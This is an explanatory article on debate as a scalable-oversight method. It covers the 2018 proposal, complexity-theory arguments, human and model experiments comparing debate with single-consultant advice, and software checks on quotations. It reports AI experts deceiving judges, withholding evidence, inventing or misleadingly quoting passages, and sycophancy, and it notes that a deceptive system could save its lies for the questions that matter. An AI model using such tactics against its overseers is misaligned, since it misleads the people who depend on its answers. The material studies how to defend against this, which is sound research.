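# Debate protocol features that let a less expert judge decide between AI systems

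## How a debate before a less expert judge works

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two capable AI systems argue about a question, and a judge who knows less than either debater decides which answer is right. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tested several features that could make the judge's job easier: questions from the judge, software that confirms quotations, rules for narrowing the dispute to one claim, and questioning copies of a debater separately.

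### Why the judge needs help

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or rank a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot do this, training produces a model that sounds truthful whether or not it is.

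How hard it is for people to supervise an AI system depends on the task. People can do some tasks themselves, and a model can learn these by copying them. There are other tasks people can't do but can judge. For example, few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can tell whether it landed one. Supervision becomes difficult when people can neither do the task nor judge the result. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which readers have no good way to grade if they don't understand the science. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that people may struggle to judge AI systems efficiently once those systems match or exceed them across a wide range of tasks.

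Debate gives every AI adviser an opponent of equal ability that gains by exposing the adviser's mistakes. This addresses the problem that a judge who asks another AI system for help with grading can't check the helper either, and the helper may be no more reliable than the system under review.

### The 2018 game

The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They are free to give the same one.
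3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum and neither can profit by helping the other.

During training, two copies of a model play this game against each other many times, much as Go programs have learned by self-play, and the judge's verdicts serve as the reward. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict those verdicts and decide most of the games. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

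Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The game continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. All the considerations for and against each destination form a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path down it. If both debaters are strong, and each steers towards the other's weakest point, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go learns something about which of them is better, even if the amateur can't assess any of the moves.

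Debate depends on a conjecture that Irving and colleagues state in their 2018 paper as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One reason to believe it is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every surrounding fact, while the opponent needs to show only one inconsistency. But a lie may also fit what the judge already believes, or be part of an argument so large that neither debater can find the step that fails (an obfuscated argument). Irving and colleagues treat the conjecture as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

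If the conjecture holds, the game should be honest under optimal play, meaning that telling the truth wins when each debater uses the best strategy available against the other. A debater that cares only about winning then has no reason to lie. This property applies only to the intended end point of training, and no one knows whether training will get there. A clumsy honest debater can still lose to a skilful liar, and a model halfway through training may be neither honest nor skilful. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the proposal, acknowledged that although self-play had worked well for Go and other games, there was no theoretical guarantee that it would find optimal play in debate.

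### What the theorem gives

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Complexity theory generally treats a computation as manageable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. A method that takes n³ steps needs a thousand times as many steps when the input is ten times as long. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps soon becomes impractical, because every additional bit of input doubles the number of steps.

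Four classes of problem matter here. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. For example, a completed sudoku grid is quick to check even though filling it in is slow. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. NEXP is defined like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the general notation NTIME(T) for problems whose "yes" answers have a proof checkable in time T. Each of the four classes contains the one before it. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much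 larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Now replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question q and whatever the debaters have written and outputs yes or no. Used alone, H can answer only questions in P. Add one adviser, who supplies a statement x to persuade it, and the answer is "yes" when some x exists for which H(q, x) = 1. That is NP. Add an opponent, who replies with y, and the condition becomes

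∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all". Irving and colleagues' theorem concerns what happens when the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question: for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play gives the right answer. Cross-examination, a later addition to the game, raises the ceiling to NEXP.

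Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can catch a false answer without working out the true one. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice divides it into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second figure again, and she divides it into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. When Bob challenges the last figure, Alice has to name a prime in that range. She says 15, which the judge rejects because it is 3 times 5. The judge only had to check that each pair of figures added up, and then test one number. If Alice had given the true count of six, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge. Each division halves the range, so a false count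 of the primes up to a billion would come down to one number after about 30 divisions.

The judge can decide a debate without reading most of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one step as wrong. The judge reads only which step is in dispute, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation made up of m elementary logical operations, this takes at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million operations. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

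These numbers depend on assumptions that no real debate meets. The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie. It also assumes a judge who is, in the paper's words, "limited but free of error", meaning that H may be slow and simple but never gets the final small step wrong. Finally, it assumes that the debaters play optimally, which requires training to have succeeded. Irving and colleagues themselves call the results analogies.

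Later theory has relaxed the first assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even when its own computing time is limited. The assumption about the judge has been harder to relax. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question, and studies how to consult it as rarely as possible. This is a sensible way to study how much human oversight a debate needs, but the mathematics doesn't cover whether the human judges well.

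### What the judge still has to do

For a human judge, "checking the last step" turns out to be several jobs, and they can fail separately.

The judge first needs evidence. The answer may depend on a document or image too large for a person to examine in full, so the debaters show the judge small parts of it. This helps only if they cannot fake those parts. For example, if the judge never sees a coin, two debaters can argue indefinitely about whether it came up heads.

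A less expert judge may also not know what to ask. In the holiday example, the judge never thought of the passport and would have chosen Bali without Alice's objection.

A debate may also be too long to follow even when each step is simple. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can take in only three at a time. The theorem still holds under this restriction, but they suspected that people might do worse.

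A debater can change the meaning of a word during a debate. They might call a drug safe, meaning that it rarely kills, and two replies later rely on "safe" to mean that it has no side effects. Each statement looks fine on its own, so the judge has to notice that the word is used in two different senses.

Finally, the judge has to decide the last claim correctly, sometimes without understanding its terms. Suppose both debaters accept that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique. If Alice still denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who knows none of these terms can see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues nevertheless expected the example to leave readers uneasy, since the unfamiliar words might hide a flaw. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument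 by whether one already believes its conclusion, and about questions that require weighing many pieces of weak evidence together, where following one line of argument may not be enough.

| Demand on the judge | Feature meant to reduce it |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the evidence | Verified quotations, which software has matched word for word with the source text |
| Knowing what to ask | An opposing debater who raises objections; in interactive debate, the judge's own questions too |
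| Following a long argument | Recursion, which makes one disputed subclaim the subject of the next round |
| Noticing a shift in meaning | Cross-examination of copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another |
| Deciding the last claim correctly | Recursion makes the claim smaller, but the judge must still decide it |

### Two ways of making a judge weaker

Debate is hard to test because it is meant for questions whose answers the supervisors do not know, and an experimenter who does not know the answer cannot score the judge. Experimenters usually choose questions that experts can answer, give them to a non-expert judge, and measure how close a debate brings that judge to expert accuracy. They then have to decide what the judge should lack that the experts have.

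In a hidden-evidence test, the experts can read a source that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and their first experiment used this design. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, each committed to a claim about which digit it was, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was a small image classifier, which named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. If the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4%. This was a toy experiment, in which the debaters could search through possible moves using the judge itself to score them, but it showed that making the liar commit to one answer helps the honest debater considerably.

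The standard material for debates in ordinary language has been QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 reading-comprehension questions about 381 English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Each question has four answer options and was written by someone who had read the full text. To find the difficult questions, the researchers gave five people per question 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. A question went into the QuALITY-HARD subset, about half of the total, if most of these people got it wrong but people with unlimited time got it right. Readers with enough time scored 93.5% overall and 89.1% on the hard questions.

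The best model the researchers tried in 2021 scored 55.4%, partly because many models then could not take in a whole article. That limit was gone within two years, but the dataset still works for debate research because the debaters get the text and the judge does not. Michael and colleagues used hard questions about science-fiction stories and kept two options for each, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge is of little use because the stories are invented. In 91% of their debates, the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so the judge saw no more than about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

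This design is clean but limited. A debater can supply the text the judge lacks by quoting the right sentence, but reading out more of a proof may not help a judge who can't follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made this point in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They expected the gap between people and very capable AI systems to include mathematics, logic and creativity as well as access to facts.

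Researchers have also run visible-problem tests, in which the judge sees the whole question but is less able than the debaters to solve it. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used both weaker models and people without expertise in the scientific topics under debate. These tests are closer to the situation that debate is meant for, but they are harder to control because the judge may already know the answer. A high score after a debate is therefore little evidence by itself that the debate helped. To account for this, Kenton and colleagues had the judge models answer the same questions without a debate, and Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. The size of the ability gap between judges and debaters is also uncertain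 because it is estimated from general benchmark scores, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge the limits of that measure.

Kenton and colleagues found that the benefit of debate depended on what the judge could see. When the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, the judge answered more accurately with a debate than without one. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage.

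## Two opposing experts compared with a single consultant

A judge may reach the right answer in a debate because of evidence that a single expert could have supplied. To find out what the opponent adds, researchers need a comparison with only one expert. Michael and colleagues devised one, called consultancy, for their 2023 experiments. The judge talks to one expert, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

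### How a consultancy runs

The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The consultant must defend one of them, chosen at random. The judge knows which answer the consultant was assigned, but not whether it is right. The judge and consultant then take turns writing. The judge can ask for a passage from the text, question an explanation or say what is still in doubt, and ends the session when ready to decide. A consultant with the wrong answer can't refuse to reply, because the judge would guess that the answer is wrong.

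Michael and colleagues kept the amount of material per round equal in the two formats. A debater could write 750 characters per turn and a consultant 1,500, and the consultant's limit on quotation was also twice the debater's. The researchers ranked the judges on a leaderboard by the average of this score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge assigned to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, while one who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. The small penalty for each extra round discourages them from continuing until they have read most of the story. The experts' score depended only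 on how much probability the judge gave to their answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

One reason for making the consultant wrong half the time is to measure how much the judge contributes. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge who accepted everything would score 90% without doing any supervision. When the consultant is right half the time, accepting everything scores only 50%, so any accuracy above that has to come from the judge's own work. Guessing in a debate between one right and one wrong answer also scores 50%, so the judge's accuracy in the two settings can be compared.

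The other reason is that consultancy resembles a way developers train models. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst-case variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both, one person deals with one expert who knows more and whom the person can't simply trust. Researchers have found that models trained this way can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. Consultancy is designed so that in half of all sessions the expert gives false advice and tries hard to mislead. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained in the ordinary way may be right more than half the time.

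### What the opponent does

Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back, and the consultant has to argue that the ship was low on fuel. The story mentions a falling fuel gauge on one page and, some pages later, a radio message ordering the ship home. The consultant quotes the gauge and leaves out the message. The judge could ask whether anyone contacted the captain, but has no particular reason to. In a debate, the other expert, who has read the same story and wants the consultant's answer to lose, quotes the message.

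In a debate, the judge can also treat an opponent's failure to object as some evidence for a claim. If a debater says that no message reached the ship and the opponent doesn't dispute it, the judge has some reason to believe it, because the opponent could have won the argument by quoting a passage that contradicted it. A consultant's claim gains no support from going unchallenged, since nobody is there to challenge it. The judge can only rely on an opponent's silence if the opponent is competent. If the opponent overlooks the radio message, the false claim becomes more believable than it would have been in a consultancy.

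The experiment with human experts fits this account. Consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters against 362), yet judges moved much further towards the right answer in each round of debate than in each round of consultancy. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants had to rely on quotations because nothing else they said was credible, while debaters could also use claims the other side had failed to refute.

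### Human experts and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student trained in Jewish legal argument. The researchers used the hard QuALITY questions except those that readers had marked as answerable from a sentence or two, because one quotation might have settled them.

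The group completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, replaced the human experts in some of them, but the judges were always human.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

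With human experts, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. Debates were about two-thirds as long as consultancies and showed the judge 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8%. No format could have reached 100% accuracy, because some of the questions were arguable. The researchers estimated the ceiling at about 92.5%, based on the debaters' ratings of the questions.

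The accuracy result is statistically weak. Its p-value was 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in the debates and 25 in the consultancies. With one fewer wrong verdict in the consultancies, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. The researchers also added consultancy only in June, when the judges had already practised debate for months and the group of participants had partly changed. They ran partial checks for such differences, but judging from this experiment alone, the true gap could easily be 3 or 17 points rather than the measured 10.

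Michael and colleagues read every session with human experts in which the judge chose wrongly, and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This can't happen in the same way in a debate, because the honest debater has the evidence too. The most common cause of failed debates, at 46%, was that the honest debater did not use the story well. The next most common, at 38%, was that the judge overlooked a clear argument, and some judges stopped too early.

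More skilful experts should make debate fail less often and consultancy fail more often, because an honest debater will miss fewer passages while a dishonest consultant will hide them better. This prediction about capable AI systems is the main reason to care about a 10-point gap on science-fiction stories, but it is uncertain because the dishonest debater would also improve.

The GPT-4 results did not support debate. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference well within chance. As a debater, GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted. It was also worse at deceiving judges than dishonest human consultants, who fooled them 40% of the time. Judges reached the right answer in 87% of consultancies when GPT-4 defended the wrong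 one, but in only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie shows the judge which answer is wrong, whereas an honest consultant never gives a comparably clear sign.

Replacing GPT-4 with human experts raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Both changes are in the direction expected from the error analysis, but neither is statistically significant on its own. People also differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill at argument, so a proper test would vary the skill of one kind of expert and hold everything else constant.

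### Making the experts more persuasive

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of hidden-evidence test with AI experts, using QuALITY stories. Every debate and consultancy lasted three rounds. A consultant could write 300 words at a time and each debater 150, so the judge read about as much in either format. The experts could support their claims with verified quotations.

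The main way of varying the experts' persuasiveness was best-of-N sampling. On each turn, the expert model writes N versions of its argument, and a second model, called the preference model, picks the one it rates most likely to convince the judge. Only that version enters the transcript. With N = 1 there is no selection, and with N = 16 the judge sees the top-rated of sixteen attempts. This is a substitute for training the expert to win, and it takes less compute because the expert model itself doesn't change.

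The preference model had no access to the story and wasn't told which answer was right. It selected arguments purely for persuasiveness, for honest and dishonest experts alike. If lies had been easier to make convincing than the truth, more selection should have made judges less accurate.

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament. The debaters were versions of four language models that differed in how much selection was applied to their candidate arguments, and some also revised their arguments after criticism from another model. Both debaters in each pair argued both sides of a question, so neither benefited from being assigned the easier answer. From the results, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each debater. On this scale, which is also used in chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. They also calculated separate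 ratings for defending right answers and for defending wrong ones.

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a fresh set of questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The same was true of two other models used as judges.

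In consultancy, by contrast, selection lowered the judge's accuracy because it made consultants with the wrong answer more persuasive by a larger margin than those with the right one. Khan and colleagues think this happened because training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending false ones. Dishonest consultants therefore had more room to improve, and picking the best of sixteen attempts gave them a chance to find deceptive approaches that worked. Dishonest debaters had the same chance, but they also faced opponents whose replies had been selected in the same way.

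The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with N = 16 as the experts. The researchers recruited 21 human judges through an annotation company, choosing them for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another, without considering their accuracy. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
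| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were again 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, this time with more data. Debate was ahead both when judges only read the transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the experts (p = 0.048). Consultancy raised human accuracy from 60% to 78% but barely helped the model judge. For comparison, a model judge that could read the full story scored 92.5%.

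The causes of error also matched the earlier study. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Khan and colleagues point out that when a consultancy judge's questioning turns up no contrary passage, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding one.

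In Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, debate beat consultancy using GPT-4 without any selection for persuasiveness. Michael and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4, also without selection, and found no advantage for debate, which suggests that the lack of selection doesn't explain their result. The two teams used different prompts and ran their sessions differently, which may account for some of the difference. Chance may also have contributed, since Michael and colleagues' comparison rested on only 163 sessions.

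The evidence for the persuasiveness trend comes almost entirely from model judges. When Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters with human judges, accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend, but it was about the same for both debaters despite their very different ratings. The trend was also less pronounced when the preference model and the judge were different models. Best-of-16 is mild pressure compared with training, in which a debater might play many thousands of games and find tricks that sixteen attempts would miss. The models had also been trained in ways that favour honesty, and they often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for models disposed to deceive.

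### Is the consultant too weak an opponent for debate?

In consultancy, the expert argues for an answer picked at random, and nobody would choose to get advice that way. A developer who didn't use debate would let the AI system give the answer it preferred, and the comparison with consultancy doesn't measure how well that would work.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let q be the share of sessions in which the consultant is right, a the judge's accuracy in those sessions, and b the judge's accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Overall accuracy is then

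qa + (1 − q)b.

In Michael and colleagues' sessions with human consultants, dishonest consultants succeeded 40% of the time, so b was 60%. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if exactly half the consultants were right, a must have been about 88%. The formula then gives these results for consultants who are right more often.

| How often the consultant is right | Judge's accuracy after a consultancy | Accuracy from always accepting the consultant's answer |
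|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 100% | 88% | 100% |

Debate, at 84% accuracy, is no longer ahead of consultancy once the consultant is right about 86% of the time. At nearly the same point, judges start to do worse than if they simply accepted all the consultant's advice. With a consultant who is right 90% of the time, the judge wrongly rejects good advice in about 11 sessions out of 100 and correctly rejects bad advice in only 4. This calculation assumes that judges behave the same way however reliable the consultant is. In practice they would probably learn to trust a reliable one, which would raise a and lower b.

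*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) made the objection systematically and proposed a stronger comparison. In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend. During training, its reward is the judge's confidence that the chosen answer is right. After training, the user takes the answer the expert picks. Roger pointed out that ordinary training on human feedback is much closer to this than to standard consultancy, because the model decides what to say.

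Roger argues that a possibly deceptive system can be allowed to choose its side, because the reward favours the right answer whenever the truth is easier to argue for. Suppose the best case for the right answer would leave the judge 80% confident in it, and the best case for the wrong answer would leave the judge 60% confident in that. In ordinary consultancy, the judge sides with the consultant either way and is right half the time. In open consultancy, the expert earns 0.8 for defending the right answer and 0.6 for defending the wrong one, so training pushes it towards the right one.

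Roger also described situations in which open consultancy would beat debate as well. In one, the judge's reaction to any particular argument is very erratic. The right answer is slightly more convincing on average, but this advantage is too small to matter much in a single debate, so the verdict is close to random. An expert in training can't predict the judge's reactions either, so it does best by arguing for whichever answer is more convincing on average, which is the right one. In another situation, the answer depends on a long calculation whose result nobody can predict. A debater who already has a side to defend has little reason to do the calculation honestly, because half the time the result will favor the other side. An expert who is free to choose can do the calculation before committing to an answer. Roger gave a 0.7 probability that a properly trained open consultant would beat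 both consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

A researcher who worked on the 50/50 experiments replied under Roger's post that they had included consultancy to measure how much a judge learns from each format, not as a practical way of getting answers. This is easiest to measure when the judge starts with no information about the answer. The researcher also argued that a model trained through debate would, as in open consultancy, learn to pick answers that it expects to win with, so the fair comparison would be between open consultancy and an equally open form of debate. Roger accepted the point about training and agreed that the 50/50 version is useful to researchers trying to get debate to work, but he still thought it was the wrong comparison for anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert.

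Khan, who had led the persuasiveness experiments, disputed that the truth is easier to argue for when there is only one expert. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one would probably accept it. In a debate, the judge hears both and has to choose between them. The judge's confidence in the two answers must then add to 100%, whereas two consultants in separate sessions could each leave the judge 80% confident in opposite answers.

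Open consultancy does badly if the premise is false. If the two numbers in the earlier example were swapped, so that the wrong answer could be made 80% convincing and the right one 60%, the expert would earn more by defending the wrong answer. It would do so every time, and the user would always be wrong. Ordinary consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger responded that a supervisor who knew a question was like this should decide at random instead of asking an AI system. But the supervisor generally doesn't know which questions are like this.

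This is also the best argument for testing the worst case. The 90% row in the table above is reassuring only if you know that the consultant is right 90% of the time. On questions that people can't check, nobody knows this figure, and further training could lower it without anyone noticing. A deceptive system could also save its lies for the questions where they matter. The supervisor therefore needs to know how well the judge does when the expert is wrong, and 60% is a poor result. Michael and colleagues expect such failures to become more frequent and harder to detect as models get better at arguing.

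The 50/50 comparison shows that an opponent helps a judge who has no other reason to trust an expert, and the experiments with human judges support this reasonably well. But it can't show that debate is the best way to get answers from an AI system that is usually right. Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate for very capable systems, because the exchange between two arguments often matters, but considered it an open empirical question how capable systems must be before this happens. Kenton and colleagues included a version of open consultancy in their 2024 experiments, though their models had not been trained for debate or consultancy.

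### Judges who already have an opinion

In both QuALITY experiments, the judges knew nothing about the story and had no stake in the answer. On many important questions, people already have some knowledge or a stake. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people with firm views on COVID-19 to decide whether factual claims about it were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Even someone who is right about masks in general may get a claim like this wrong.

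The researchers selected 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles. They recruited 68 judges from an initial pool of 650 people. Half of the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. They then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and could ask questions. After the last round, they answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The consultant argued for an assigned answer, as in the earlier studies. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 consultations.

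The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The final gap of 10 points is the same as in the two earlier experiments, although both final accuracies are much lower. In the published version of the study, which also covers claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

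Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference between debate and consultancy on COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both formats, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them could easily be chance (p = 0.2). So the study gives good evidence that an opponent protects people who start out with mainstream views from being misled, but much weaker evidence that debate corrects sceptics better than consultancy does.

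Much of debate's protective effect came from talking judges out of fewer correct answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, against 8.6% of debates. When a consultant contradicted the judge, judges who had been wrong ended up with the right answer 75% of the time, but judges who had been right kept their answer only 49% of the time. Judges could change their minds, but with one adviser they had trouble telling good reasons for doing so from bad ones.

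Debate also gave judges a better sense of how much they knew. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they stated and the actual outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25, so judges did worse after consultancies than they would have by saying 50% every time. They were still overconfident after debates, especially when they felt most certain.

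Language models also served as judges in place of the people. When told to judge with the background and beliefs of one of the human participants, GPT-4o was 78.5% accurate after debates in which the debaters knew that background. Without such a persona it was 69.8% accurate, about the same as the people. Every kind of judge tested was more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

Roger's objection is stronger here than for the stories. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that human judges were about 84% accurate when the consultant was right and 37% accurate when it was wrong. By the formula above, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. A capable model with access to scientific sources might well be right that often if it could choose its own side. But the judges did worse than chance when the consultant was wrong, so consultancy would depend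 on the model choosing its side honestly.

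## Quotations checked by software

An opponent can contradict a false claim, but the judge then has to decide which debater to believe. If one debater says the ship's captain received a radio message and the other says he didn't, a judge who can't read the story can't check who is right. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer is right. In the QuALITY experiments, debaters could therefore quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine.

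### How the check works

Khan and colleagues' system checks a quotation in four steps:

1. The debater puts a passage between two tags that mark it as a quotation.
2. The software strips the punctuation and capital letters from the passage and from the story, then searches the story for exactly the same run of words.
3. If it finds them, it changes the tag to "v_quote", for verified. If it doesn't, it changes the tag to "u_quote", for unverified.
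4. The judge reads the argument with these labels, under an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

The software ignores any passage quoted without tags, and the judge is supposed to treat it as unverified. The debaters also see the labels, starting in the next round. They were instructed to point out when an opponent offered no direct quotations, and were warned that repeating a quotation would gain them nothing.

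The software verifies only quotations that match the story word for word, so an honest debater who gets one word wrong receives the same label as one who invents a sentence. A quotation that joins two distant sentences with an ellipsis also fails, because the words are not next to each other in the story. The software ignores punctuation, which makes the check more forgiving but lets some changes of meaning through. If the story contains "He was dead?", a debater could quote it as "He was dead." and the software would verify it.

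Michael and colleagues used human experts and a simpler display. Their platform highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and listed them beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story, which helped the judge work out what happened when. After pilot debates, the researchers limited each turn to 750 characters, at most 250 of them quotation. Experts did not always fill longer turns, and shorter turns sometimes left too little room for a complete argument.

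A limit on quotation also protects the experiment, because a judge who could read the whole story could ignore the debate. Bowman (2023) noted this risk in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters who each quoted 250 new characters per round would reveal a whole story in about 55 rounds.

The check also affects what debaters write. Khan and colleagues' system labelled the quotations in several candidate arguments before choosing the most persuasive one, so an argument with a failed quotation could lose to one whose quotations were genuine. The same models used more verified quotations on average when their arguments were selected this way or revised after criticism. Weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*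 (2024) trained its debaters to win, again with verified quotations marked in the transcript.

### What a verified quotation proves

A verified label guarantees that the quoted words appear in the source in that order, but not that they are relevant or keep the meaning they had in context. A debater could quote "Tomas opened the airlock" from the sentence "Nobody believed that Tomas opened the airlock", and the software would mark the quotation as verified.

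Even a complete sentence can mislead. Suppose a judge has to decide whether Tomas or Ilse opened the airlock on a space station, and the right answer is Ilse. The debater defending Tomas quotes this passage:

> "I opened the airlock," Tomas told the captain.

The quotation is genuine, it is about the right event, and it seems to settle the question. The other debater replies with a sentence from two pages later:

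> Tomas had slept through the alarm, but he would not let Ilse be punished.

This quotation is also genuine, and it shows that the confession was false. Both quotations have the same label, so the judge can't use the label to decide which one to rely on. The judge has to notice that the first quotation reports what a character said, while the second is the narrator's account of what happened. If the debater defending Tomas claims that the second quotation is only the captain's theory, the opponent can quote the surrounding lines to show otherwise.

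The software could not have found the second passage, because it only checks the quotations that debaters submit. It stops an opponent from replying with an invented quotation, but it doesn't detect omissions, so the opponent has to point those out.

A quotation also cannot show that something is missing from the story. A debater who claims that someone saw Tomas near the airlock can quote the sighting if there is one, but an opponent who claims that nobody did can only point out that the first has not quoted such a passage.

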